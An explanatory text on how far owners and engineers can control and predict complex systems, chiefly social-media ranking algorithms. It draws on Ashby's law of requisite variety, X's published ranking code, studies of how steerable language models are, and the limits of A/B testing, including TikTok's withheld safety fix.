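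Rearranging the letters would not help her, provided that no outcome appears twice in the same column. Under that condition an outcome can appear at most once for each response, so it can cover at most as many disturbances as she has responses. It follows that:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Ashby called the number of distinct possibilities "variety". If we measure variety in bits, by taking logarithms to base 2, the division becomes a subtraction:

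variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

This is the law of requisite variety, from which Chin and colleagues took their requirement of enough capacity. With 64 disturbances and 8 responses, at least 64 ÷ 8 = 8 outcomes remain. In bits, this is 6 − 3 = 3. The controller would need 64 responses to have any chance of reducing the outcomes to one. Even those might not be enough, because the law sets only a minimum and they could be the wrong responses.

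The result depends on the assumption about columns, which means that if the controller always gave the same response, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome. If up to four disturbances can lead to the same outcome under the same response, each outcome can cover 32 disturbances, and the minimum number of outcomes falls from eight to two.

The controller also has to be able to tell the disturbances apart. If her reports sort all 64 into only four kinds, she has grounds for at most four different responses, and at least 16 outcomes remain however many buttons she has. Too little information thus has the same effect as too few responses. (A separate theorem by Conant and Ashby connects good regulation with having a model of the system.)

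The controller's speed matters for the same reason. Suppose that a market moves up or down at random every second and that every sequence of moves calls for different trades. The disturbances then amount to 60 bits a minute. A risk officer who can choose among eight responses once a minute supplies at most 3 bits. Unless the trading program handles the other 57 bits, they go uncontrolled.

### Ways round the limit

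The easiest way to work within the limit is to accept a range of outcomes. Eight responses to 64 disturbances may be enough for an owner if the eight outcomes that remain are all acceptable to her. A bank that wants its rate of missed payments to stay between 2% and 4% needs far fewer responses than one that insists on exactly 3%.

The controller can also reduce the disturbances. A tortoise's shell protects it from many kinds of blow without the tortoise having to respond. A platform that makes new accounts wait a day before posting may likewise prevent many kinds of spam attack. Sometimes there are fewer kinds of disturbance than the controller first thought. Six yes-or-no features of an attack make 64 combinations, but if three always occur together, only 16 combinations happen, and eight responses could reduce those to two outcomes. Ashby thought that finding such a pattern was the only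 hope for a controller who could neither lower her standards nor gain capacity.

Otherwise she needs more responses, which people usually get by automating. This works well because disturbances repeat. A series of 400 attacks, each of one of three kinds, can come in 3⁴⁰⁰ different orders. That is far more than anyone could plan for, but a program with one rule for each kind can handle every order. Such a program can have more capacity than the person who wrote it.

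Automation can increase a person's control. If a thermostat keeps a room at exactly the temperature on its dial, whatever the weather, whoever sets the dial has complete control of the temperature. She needs only enough responses to choose a number on the dial. A ranking system that kept readers well informed, whatever people posted, would give the same kind of control to an owner who wanted readers to be well informed.

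But somebody then has to control the ranking system, which is an automated response to an enormous variety of readers and posts. The ways it can optimize for the wrong thing or break down are themselves disturbances, so Ashby's law applies to them too. If the system can fail in 64 ways that need different remedies, an owner with eight remedies is no better off than before. She could add a second program to monitor the first, but then somebody has to control the second. The chain can end with a person only where the remaining failures are few enough for her to tell apart and deal with. This is easy with a thermostat, because the room is either too hot or too cold. It may be similarly easy for the owner of a feed to deal with a sudden drop in visits. But a slow change in what readers believe could have many causes, and she may not be able to tell them apart.

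### Dewhurst's objection

In *The Status of Requisite Variety*, Dewhurst (1991) argues that Ashby's result is "not a generally applicable law but a limited tautology". He says people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and that they may miss options when they design controllers.

It is hard to deny that the law is a tautology. Ashby himself pointed out that it is a theorem about tables, which no experiment could overturn, and compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot. But a truth of arithmetic can still show that a claim is false. For example, we can reject, without an experiment, a timetable that puts nine classes into eight rooms at the same hour.

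The word "limited" is a bigger problem. The law's minimum applies to a real system only if the assumption about columns holds, which is an empirical question, and often it doesn't. A locked door keeps out burglars with very different plans, and an off switch turns all 64 disturbances into the same outcome, no feed at all. Someone who counted threats and responses and then declared a system uncontrollable could easily overlook a crude response that handles every threat at once. Dewhurst warns about this kind of mistake.

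He accepts that requisite variety is one strategy among others for certain situations. The law also still holds where disturbances need different responses, because a controller with too few responses will fail against some of them. For example, an official who can only accept or reject a benefits decision cannot apply three different remedies to a wrong income figure, a mistaken identity and an outdated rule. So when a firm says that a small team controls a very large system, it is fair to ask what makes up for the team's limited range of responses. Something has to, such as a barrier that stops most disturbances or a single response that works against many of them.

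### A specification for controllable AI

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have turned some of these ideas into industry guidance in *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which sets two conditions. The system must be able to present its states to a controller in a way that makes control possible. It must also accept and carry out the controller's instructions to move from one state to another. These conditions resemble observability and controllability, but the second is weaker than Kalman's controllability because it does not require that the controller be able to bring the system to any chosen state.

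Designers decide what counts as a state. ISO/IEC recommends that each state be meaningful to the business, last long enough for people to test it, be visible to qualified people through means such as logs, and be reachable through a defined set of operations. A system is "out of control" when it is in an unsafe state and can't receive or carry out feasible instructions, perhaps because a connection has failed. A ranking system that logs whether it is running normally and carries out commands to pause or restart could meet both conditions for those states. The test would cover readers' wellbeing only if the designers had included it among the states.

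The controller need not be a person either. ISO/IEC defines a controller as an authorised human or another external agent, which may use machine learning. It treats a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the work and one that controls it. The specification describes controllability in this sense as a technical precondition of human oversight. A firm could meet that precondition by having one program supervise another, which would leave Ashby's problem of the second controller unsolved.

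### Testing whether people can steer generative models

Kalman's matrices are of little use when nobody can write a system's equations in a manageable form, as is the case with generative models, which produce text or images. Researchers still apply control theory to language models. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes how they treat these models as systems with states and steer them through prompts, changes to their parameters or changes to their internal activity.

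*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) estimates controllability by sampling rather than from the equations. It defines the reachable set as all the output values that some input can produce from a given starting prompt. A model is controllable over a range of values if every value in the range is reachable from every starting prompt. In practice, the paper only requires each value to be reachable from a large share of starting prompts, such as 90%.

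To estimate a reachable set, they divide the possible outputs into N bins, try many randomly chosen inputs and record which bins the outputs fall into. The number of trials, m, has to satisfy:

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) ÷ log(1 − p))

Here p is the smallest probability at which a bin counts as reachable, and δ is the accepted risk of missing a bin at least that probable. With ten bins and both p and δ at 5%, 104 trials are enough. The procedure is then repeated from many starting prompts, and only the values that appear in every reachable set are kept. The guarantee requires bounded outputs and independent samples, but it holds regardless of how the model works.

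In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for stories with a given degree of formality between 0 and 1. A separate program scored each story. If the score was off, the model received a message with the requested and achieved scores and tried again, for up to five rounds. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models was fully controllable. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach the whole range by the fifth round, but SmolLM3-3B could not. The models often overshot, even though the messages indicated which way to correct.

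A model could be fully controllable and still not give people what they asked for. If it answered every request for a formality of 0.2 with 0.8, and every request for 0.8 with 0.2, it could reach both values but would mislead anyone who took the numbers literally. Cheng and colleagues therefore measured the gap between request and result separately. In tests without examples on Qwen models of different sizes, larger models could reach more of the range, but the average gap for the largest, which had 14 billion parameters, was still about 0.25, compared with about 0.33 for random scores.

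Results varied greatly with the task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers and text of a requested length. Image models did worse. When asked for a specific number of objects between 0 and 20, the best one was typically off by about 3.5, and none gave reliable control over where an object appeared.

The researchers checked that some prompt could produce the degrees of formality they wanted, so these failures show that the standard requests were unreliable, not that the models were incapable. The guarantees also hold only for the inputs, starting prompts and measurements that the tester chose. All the language models were far smaller than the leading commercial models of 2026, which may well be easier to steer on such simple tasks.

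The method could suit a ranking system, because the tester doesn't need to see the code. An engineer could vary the weights within the limits her firm allows, start from many reading histories and record which combinations of outcomes ever occur. In related work, researchers have asked which posts a reader can bring into her own feed. The engineer's test would be slower than one on a chatbot, because a chatbot's story takes seconds to score, while a change in readers' wellbeing might take months to appear.

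## Checking understanding: what must be known to control a system

Cheng and colleagues measured how well people can steer a language model without examining how it works. A controller may not need to understand a system at all, depending on what "understand" means. It could mean knowing how the parts connect, why one person got a particular result, or how the whole system responds to a change. People often have one kind of understanding without the others, so each needs its own test.

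### Knowing the parts

An engineer knows the parts of a system if she can say what each one does, what it receives and where its output goes. An examiner can test her by picking one of yesterday's decisions, asking her to name every component that affected it, and comparing her answer with the system's logs.

She should also be able to say which parts of the code are unused. In X's 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer found code from 2023 that the For You feed no longer used. It referred to 36 settings that the release did not define, including some for filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. Anyone who had not checked whether the code still ran could have accused X of using a filter it had abandoned.

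A part can also run without affecting what people see. The same release has a place for Grok, the company's language model, to label each post's political leaning. A comment in the code describes the label as being for metrics only, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or ranking step that used it. They could not tell whether services outside the release used it. An engineer at X would have to know whether they do to pass the test.

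### Explaining one result

A simple credit scorecard makes a single decision easy to explain. A clerk can tell an applicant that two missed payments lowered her score by 30 points and that she fell 20 points short. Anyone can check this by removing the missed payments and recalculating the score.

The same test works on a feed. An engineer names the factor she thinks brought a post into a reader's feed, removes that factor, and runs the ranking again with everything else unchanged. If the post stays where it was, her explanation was probably wrong.

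On X, part of the answer is simple arithmetic for anyone who can see the model's predictions. Antipov reports that the weights published in August 2026 value copying a post's link at 40 times a like. Suppose the model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a copied link, and gives post B chances of 4% and 0.5%. If a like counts as 1 and we ignore all other reactions:

Post A: 1 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.001 = 0.14

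Post B: 1 × 0.04 + 40 × 0.005 = 0.24

Post B ranks higher because the model predicts that the reader will copy its link. It is much harder to explain why the model predicts this, since a trained network computes the prediction from her whole history. The engineer can delete one of the reader's past actions and see whether the prediction falls. It helps that, according to X's README, the model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so changing those candidates does not change the post's score.

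But past actions can be redundant. If the reader has copied links to ten gardening posts, removing any one of these actions may change almost nothing, which doesn't mean gardening didn't matter. The engineer should look for the smallest set of actions whose removal takes the post out of the feed. Even then, she will know which actions mattered but not why the model treats them as it does.

She also needs the original inputs. Bekavac and Mayer point out that X stores the labels Grok gives a post, and that Grok might label the same post differently on a second run. A firm that keeps its model but throws away the labels may be unable to reconstruct a decision.

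### Knowing how the whole system responds

One way to test this kind of understanding is to ask the engineers to write down, before they try a change, which outcomes it will affect, in which direction and by how much. They then make the change for some users and compare the results with their predictions. Experts often get such predictions wrong.

A correct prediction may come from memory rather than understanding. Someone who has watched the firm raise the weight on replies ten times can guess what the eleventh increase will do. The test should include changes unlike any the firm has made before, and the engineers should give reasons for their predictions. Suppose one of them predicts more quarrels and explains that the model can't tell an angry reply from a friendly one. She should expect a larger effect on political posts than on recipes. If the two effects are equal, her explanation is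 probably wrong, even if she predicted the total correctly.

The tracing condition is about a system's effects rather than its code, so a product manager who has never read the code might do well on this test even where an engineer who wrote half of it might fail. The manager's knowledge matters more for responsibility.

### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) presents a famous argument that control requires a model of the system. A regulator here is whatever chooses the responses, such as a person, a thermostat or a program. Taken literally, the title means that nobody can control a feed well without a model of it.

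The proof starts from a measure of success. Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if it makes the outcomes vary as little as possible, and they measure the variation by its entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

Imagine a thermostat that detects whether a room is cold, mild or hot. In a hot room it sometimes cools the air, which makes the room comfortable, and sometimes does nothing, which leaves the room hot. If comfort is the more common outcome overall, the thermostat could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always cooling hot rooms. The same reasoning applies to every state, so a regulator that minimizes this entropy produces only one outcome in each state.

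It might still alternate between two responses that lead to the same outcome, such as two equally good air conditioners, but this would be needlessly complicated. The simplest of the best regulators always responds to a given state in the same way. For some function h:

response = h(state)

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because each state of the system corresponds to a response.

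This result is much weaker than the title suggests. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that the theorem covers only regulators without unnecessary complexity, so others may succeed without being models in this sense. The theorem also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes that this assumption does not hold for agents that can observe only part of their surroundings. The owner of a feed is certainly one of these agents.

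The function h can also be trivial. If one response works in every state, h gives that response everywhere, and the "model" contains no information about the system. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since a thermostat that keeps a room at a constant freezing temperature all year would be perfectly successful by this measure.

Virgo and colleagues prove a version that covers every good regulator, including those with limited information. Whenever an agent can regulate something, an outside observer can interpret the agent as holding and updating beliefs about its surroundings. But those beliefs may also be trivial, and the agent need not contain anything that looks like a model.

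A related result from the 1970s, the internal model principle, is more specific. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) presents both results and summarizes this one as saying that a controller can cancel a class of disturbances perfectly only if it contains a copy of the process that produces them. For example, to hold a room's temperature exactly steady against a daily cycle of heat, a controller needs an internal process that follows the same cycle. It doesn't need a model of the rest of the building, and if small errors are acceptable, it may not need the cycle either.

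None of these theorems requires a person to understand anything. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature without understanding heat. Someone must first find the right response to each situation, but the person who applies those responses can follow a table.

A controller without such a table can still correct errors as they appear, for example by lowering a weight whenever complaints rise. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ashby's argument that this method can never be perfect. If the controller always kept the error at zero, she would receive no information about the disturbances she had to counter. Some errors must therefore get through, and it matters how bad they are.

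### Medicines and untested situations

Doctors have often controlled an illness with a drug that nobody understood. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but scientists didn't know how it relieved pain until 1971, when John Vane showed that it stops the body making substances called prostaglandins. Before then, doctors used it successfully because they knew the right doses and had seen its effects in many patients.

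Thalidomide, by contrast, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies whose mothers took it while pregnant. The West German firm Grünenthal began selling it in 1957 as a safe sedative, without having tested its effects on pregnancy, and withdrew it in 1961. Scientists did not identify a protein through which it causes these defects until 2010.

Past tests can justify using a system that nobody understands, but mainly in conditions similar to those of the tests. Understanding the system helps people notice when conditions are different, but it doesn't replace testing. For example, Merck used knowledge of how drugs like aspirin work to develop Vioxx, a painkiller meant to be easier on the stomach. It withdrew the drug in 2004 after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

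Feed ranking is a harder case than medicine because tests go out of date faster. People's bodies respond to aspirin much as they did in 1899, while a feed's engineers keep retraining its model and its users keep posting new kinds of content.

Suppose an earthquake strikes a large city and a false report spreads that a dam has burst. Frightened readers copy the link to send to relatives, and the model learns to predict this. A high weight on copied links, which may have worked well in ordinary weeks, now pushes the report up everyone's feed. An engineer who knows that the score adds up predicted reactions, with no term for whether a post is true, could foresee this problem and prepare a lower weight for emergencies, even if the firm has never run an experiment during an earthquake.

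### What X's published code reveals

Twitter's first release, in March 2023, showed outsiders many of the system's parts and connections, and some of its weights. Bekavac and Mayer cite an analysis by a researcher named Messing, who reported that the system gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. If the post's author then responded to the reply in some way, the weight rose to 150 times that of a like. Messing cautioned that outsiders could not explain the ranking from the release without the underlying model, its inputs and its data.

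Outsiders can learn from the weights how the system trades one reaction against another. In *X just open sourced its algorithm*, helloai gives the old weights as about +75 for a reply with author engagement and −369 for a report. A rise of one percentage point in the chance of a report would cancel a rise of almost five points in the chance of such a reply. But without the model, outsiders could not work out either chance for a particular post.

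Outsiders' knowledge also went out of date. Musk said in 2023 that the company would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but according to Bekavac and Mayer the public copy received only two substantive updates, in July 2023 and September 2025.

To see what the 2025 version revealed, they followed a paying subscriber's reply on its way to someone who doesn't follow him. They could read one rule in full, which drops any post more than 48 hours old, and see two penalties, one for replies and one for posts by strangers. Each penalty multiplies the score by 0.75, for a combined factor of 0.5625, but these are default values that X can override. The default for all 30 ranking weights was zero, which would give every post the same score, so X must have set the real values elsewhere.

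Bekavac and Mayer learned least about the most important steps. They could see that the system sent the reply to an outside model for predictions, but not how the model made them. The code also refers to a list of "evergreen" posts, which can get extra routes into the feed if X switches those routes on. They found the list's name but not how posts get onto it.

The system that X published in January 2026 has a simpler design, but more of each decision happens inside one trained model. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* notes that X published the architecture without the weights (the model's internal parameters) or the training data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the code resembled the redacted version from 2023. So outsiders could learn how the parts connected, but they had little ability to explain a particular result or predict the effect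 of a change.

X has since filled some of these gaps. In May 2026 it added a small, trained two-layer model that anyone can run. The August release contained the ranking weights and many of the filters, and made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, as Slashdot reports.

Some of the new code does explain individual results. Onyx Digital Intelligence, in *Excluded to reduce gameability*, describes a system that looks for coordinated spam in replies. It skips threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, so someone with 500 followers can learn from the code why this system ignored the spam under her post. It also skips replies from accounts with a grey badge, which X gives to governments and international organisations. But X withheld the instructions for the language model that picks out suspected spam. According to a comment in the code, it did so to prevent people from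 gaming the system.

Explaining why a particular post ranked first remains much harder. Outsiders can now delete parts of an invented reader's history and see how the small model's predictions change, but X's live model is larger and may make different predictions from the same history.

X said the August release aimed to let people tell "why they see particular content" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). The accompanying tool shows people which labels X has put on their account or posts. That may help an author find out why few people saw her post, but a reader who wonders why a post is in her feed needs a different explanation.

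In July 2026 Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the running system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a check would make the published rules much better evidence of how the live feed works, but it would not explain what the model has learned.

### What engineers and owners understand

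X's engineers have access to much that outsiders lack, including the live settings, the full model and its training data. As a team they can probably pass the test on the system's parts, but probably none of them knows every part. Onyx Digital Intelligence reports 370,523 lines in the August release alone.

The engineers can also partly explain single results. They can break a score down into its predicted reactions and, if they have kept the inputs, run the ranking again without part of a reader's history. But they can't tell from the model's parameters alone why it made those predictions. It is harder for outsiders to judge how well the engineers understand the whole system's responses, because published code doesn't record what the engineers predicted before each change.

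The owner of a system usually knows less about its parts than her engineers do, and she doesn't need most of that knowledge. She does need to know which outcomes a change is likely to affect, how sure her engineers are, and which situations nobody has tested. She can find out by asking for written predictions and comparing them with the results. If she hears only explanations given afterwards, she can't tell whether the engineers understood the system or were guessing.

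## Checking prediction: what controlled experiments show

Large platforms can test a change on randomly chosen users and compare them with the rest, instead of relying on their engineers' guesses. This is called a controlled experiment, or A/B test. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Introduction and Motivation*, list Facebook, Twitter, Google and LinkedIn among the companies that run thousands or tens of thousands of these tests a year. When such a firm claims that it can predict what its ranking system will do, these tests are usually the source of its best evidence. To check the claim, we therefore need to know which effects a test can detect and which it will miss.

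### How a platform runs a test

Suppose engineers want to raise the weight on replies. A program randomly assigns each user to the old weights or the new ones and keeps them there until the test ends. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways the engineers didn't consider, and outside events such as elections affect both groups. Kohavi (2016), then head of Microsoft's experimentation team, points out in his talk *Online Controlled Experiments* that only the change or chance can explain a difference between the groups. Engineers use a statistical test to calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

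Comparisons without random assignment can be misleading. Microsoft found that Office 365 subscribers who saw more error messages were less likely to cancel. Kohavi, Tang and Xu explain that heavy users see more errors and also cancel less, so showing people more errors would not have stopped them from cancelling.

Before the test starts, the firm agrees on a success measure. The measure has to show effects within a week or two and still predict the long-term results the firm wants. For its search engine, Bing, Microsoft weighed revenue against measures such as how often users came back, since a test judged on revenue alone would favor filling the page with advertisements.

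The firm also chooses guardrail measures, such as crashes or loading time, that the change must not worsen. Microsoft released each change to a small share of users first, checked for large shifts in these measures within about 15 minutes, and added more users if nothing looked wrong. Gradual release limits how many people a bad change reaches, but a few minutes of data from a small group can reveal only large harms that appear quickly.

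After a successful test, the firm may give most people the new version and keep a small group, called a holdout, on the old one for months. The holdout lets engineers measure effects that accumulate over time.

Engineers must also check that the test itself worked. Kohavi gives an example in which each version should have had half the users, but one had 821,588 and the other 815,482. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 500,000 tests, so the results were not trustworthy. In another test, Microsoft's MSN home page rotated 16 featured stories instead of 12. The longer version made some people click so much that the software classified them as bots and excluded them, so clicks appeared to fall.

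### How often experts guess wrong

In 2012 a Bing employee suggested longer headlines for advertisements. His colleagues gave the idea a low priority, but more than six months later a developer tried it because it was easy to code. Within hours, suspiciously high revenue set off an alarm. According to Kohavi, Tang and Xu, the headlines raised Bing's revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

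Most ideas tested in controlled experiments do much worse than their supporters expect. Microsoft researchers reported in 2009 that about a third of the ideas the company had tested improved the measure they were meant to improve, a third made no clear difference and a third made it worse. Kohavi, Tang and Xu put the success rate at 10–20% for some measures at Bing and Google, where engineers had already made most of the easy improvements. These figures date from the 2000s and 2010s and mostly concern search and office software, so they may not hold for today's feeds. They still make it hard to believe a firm that says it foresaw the effects of a change it never tested.

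When success is rare, many apparent successes are flukes. Bing's most important measure was the number of times each user came back, and Kohavi reports that it improved in only 2 of every 10,000 tests. The usual statistical threshold lets a useless change pass as an improvement about 2.5% of the time. In 10,000 tests, about 250 useless changes would therefore appear to improve the measure by luck, compared with two real improvements. Engineers can repeat the test or demand stronger evidence, but both take more users or more time.

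Tests also overlap. In 2016 each Bing user was in more than 15 at once. If each test had five versions, there were about 30 billion (5¹⁵) possible combinations, and almost nobody saw exactly the same Bing as anyone else. Every night Microsoft's software checked each pair of tests for signs that one was changing the other's result, and it found at most about two such cases a week, usually caused by bugs. This is good evidence that engineers can normally add up the results of separate tests, but weaker evidence about larger combinations, since 300 tests make 44,850 pairs but more than four million sets of three.

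### Knowing the winner without knowing why

An experiment shows which version did better but not why. Kohavi illustrates this with James Lind, a British naval doctor who gave six treatments to six pairs of sailors with scurvy. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered. Lind didn't know that vitamin C had cured them, and he later tried treating patients with lemon juice concentrated by heating, which destroys the vitamin. His experiment was sound, but he couldn't tell which differences between fresh fruit and heated juice mattered.

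Engineers who raise the weight on replies may have the same problem. If people come back more often after the change, they may enjoy talking to friends, or they may be checking on a quarrel. The test result fits both explanations, but they lead to different predictions about what will happen during an election. Engineers could run a second test in which angry replies don't count towards the score, but ruling out each explanation may take another few weeks.

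The result is also an average. If a change makes 99% of users better off by 1 point and the other 1% worse off by 50 points, the average rises by 0.49 points and the change looks like a success. Engineers can examine the harmed group separately if they know whom to look for. Kohavi describes a sharp drop in return visits to a new mobile version of Bing. His colleagues traced the drop to a missing file that affected only one version of Apple's iOS. A platform can easily look up a phone's software version, but it may have no record of which users are depressed.

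### How many users a test needs

A small group may also contain too few people for a test to detect anything. Engineers often use this rule of thumb:

n = 16σ²/δ²

Here n is the number of users in each group, σ² is the variance of the outcome across users, and δ is the smallest difference the engineers want to detect. The 16 comes from the usual standards, which allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and require an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p).

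Suppose 5% of users write a reply during the test and the engineers want to detect a relative change of 1%, from 5% to 5.05%:

n = 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.0005² ≈ 3 million

A large platform can easily find six million users for the two groups. But suppose the engineers are worried about a serious harm that strikes 1 user in 100,000 during the test, and they want to detect a 10% rise:

n ≈ 16 × 0.00001 ÷ 0.000001² = 160 million

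The two groups together would need 320 million people, close to the population of the United States. Yet on a platform with a billion users, a 10% rise would hurt another 1,000 people over a period as long as the test. So a report of "no significant effect" on a rare harm may mean only that the test was far too small.

Engineers can run a much smaller test if they look instead for a more common warning sign, such as long runs of videos about self-harm. This helps only if someone has shown that the warning sign is correlated with the harm.

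### Effects that spread between users

According to Kohavi, Tang and Xu, one condition for a useful experiment is that users in one group have little or no effect on users in the other. Social feeds often violate this condition because people write for each other.

Suppose a new version directly makes its users write 4% more replies, and people would write another 4% in response if everyone they talked to had it. In a test on half the platform, users with the new version would write 6% more, with 4% coming from the change itself and 2% from responding to the half of their contacts who have it. Users with the old version would write 2% more for the same reason. The engineers would measure a difference of 4%, but releasing the change to everyone would raise replies by 8%.

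Competition between users can cause the opposite error. In *Why Marketplace Experimentation Is Harder Than It Seems* (2014), Blake and Coey studied an email campaign at eBay. People who received the emails bid against people who had not, so some of their gains came at the other group's expense. Simply comparing the two groups could overstate the campaign's effect by a factor of about two.

Two versions of a ranking model can affect each other even if their users never meet. If both learn from all users' reactions, each improves using data that the other produced. Brennan and colleagues call this "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025), and they found signs of it in a large test on a global recommender system. Engineers can train each version only on its own users' reactions, but each then has less data than it would after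 a full release.

For effects that pass between people, the main remedy is to assign whole communities to one version or the other. This is expensive, because people in the same community tend to behave alike and each additional member tells the engineers less. The number of users needed grows by this factor:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the size of each community and ρ is the correlation between its members. With communities of 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is about 11, so the test that needed 3 million users per group needs about 33 million. Some of the error remains because many friendships cross communities.

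### Slow effects and holdouts

Some effects take longer to appear than most tests last. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang measured one such effect at Google in *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015). Users learn to ignore advertisements if they keep seeing poor ones, and to pay attention if they see good ones. A short test misses this learning and may make showing more advertisements look worthwhile, since the extra advertisements can bring in money before users learn to ignore them.

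Hohnhold and his co-authors isolated what users had learned by showing two groups different advertisements for a long period and then showing both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from their earlier experience. The quality of past advertisements mattered most. The researchers also built a model that predicted the long-run effect from measures available in a short test, and Google halved the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages. This is impressive evidence that a firm can predict slow effects, but Google was measuring clicks, which it recorded constantly. A platform that wanted a similar model for loneliness or political trust would first have to measure those for months or years.

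Holdouts harm people if the firm is withholding something that protects them. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a confidential TikTok document that Bloomberg obtained. In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm so that users would see fewer long runs of harmful content, but kept 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. It wanted to know whether the safer feed made the app less "sticky". Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York, was in the holdout. He died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks and found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles and almost 10% broke its rules.

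One case cannot show whether he would have survived if he had been given the safer feed. Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, quotes the review as finding that the protections "did not take effect on this user by design". Two US senators asked why TikTok had included minors in groups that did not receive the protections. TikTok told Bloomberg that it continued to invest heavily in safety, including detecting and removing content that breaks its rules.

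The size of the holdout is hard to justify statistically. With everyone else as the comparison group, a holdout of about 1.5 million people is enough to detect a 1% relative change in a 5% rate. TikTok's holdout of 15 million was ten times larger than it needed to be for an outcome that common. For a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 people, even 15 million could reliably detect only a difference of about 24% or more. TikTok could have learned a good deal about engagement from a much smaller group that excluded minors.

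### Changes in what people post

A feed also affects what people choose to post, but a normal test gives them little reason to change. Suppose a new version doubles the reach of angry posts. If 1% of readers have it, an author who writes angrily reaches about 1% more people and probably won't notice, whereas her audience doubles if everyone has it.

Facebook's researchers described a change of this kind in an internal report from April 2019, which the *Wall Street Journal* quoted in 2021. In 2018, Facebook had changed its ranking to favour posts that drew comments and reshares. A Polish political party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to shift from an equal mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. This is only one party's account of its own behaviour, but a test that compared readers could not have detected the shift, since both groups would have read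 the same party's posts.

A platform can try a new version in a few countries first and see what authors there do. But with three countries in each group, random assignment no longer makes the groups alike, and an election in one country can ruin the comparison. The platform could instead give randomly chosen authors greater reach among all readers. Those authors would take attention from the others, which is the eBay problem again.

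### Outcomes that nobody measures

A test can't reveal an effect on something the platform doesn't record. New York's lawsuit against TikTok alleges that the company ran a test with this weakness. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Jones, 2026) reports the state's claim that in 2023 thousands of people who tried to reset their recommendations got a version of the tool that did nothing. To study the effect on time on the site and advertising revenue, TikTok allegedly compared them with people who had the working tool. The same comparison could have shown whether the tool reduced unwanted videos, which was why people used it. A TikTok product manager allegedly objected that the tool was about "transparency and control" and that a placebo "completely conflicts with that". TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations and says that, like most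 companies, it regularly tests new features to see how they work.

Surveys can fill some of these gaps, and outsiders can run their own tests. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days before the 2024 US election, without X's help. People who saw fewer posts expressing hostility towards the other party became about 2 points warmer towards it on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more became colder by a similar amount. X could measure the same outcome on a far larger scale by surveying its users, so a platform's owner can find out about such effects. The volunteers may differ from other users, and ten days is too short to show whether the effect would grow or fade.

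When a bank refuses a loan, it doesn't learn whether the applicant would have repaid, so it can't check its prediction. It can test such predictions by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise refuse, though it will lose money on some of these loans. Similarly, a welfare agency that inspects only the claims its software selects can't tell what the software missed unless it also inspects some of the other claims at random.

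### The Commission's finding on TikTok

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, the European Commission states that the more someone interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends. This can harm people's mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok breached the Digital Services Act both in assessing this risk and in reducing it.

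In its 2025 risk assessment, TikTok accepts that repeated viewing can harm people even if each video is within the rules. But Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the assessment gives a single set of ratings to a broad category that also includes overuse and social comparison. The assessment has little information on what people see after a first video, such as how often similar videos follow or whether they become more extreme.

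The evidence that TikTok's safeguards work is also weak. Its "dispersion" models are meant to break up runs of similar videos that don't violate its rules, but TikTok supports its lower risk rating after safeguards with figures on videos it removed for violating those rules. Isola observes that these figures can't show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme. For the tools that users operate themselves, TikTok counted how many people used them but didn't measure what happened to their feeds.

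TikTok could have used its 2021 holdout to answer much the same question. Some people had a version meant to prevent long runs of harmful videos and others did not, so TikTok could have compared how long the runs were in each group without putting anyone at additional risk.

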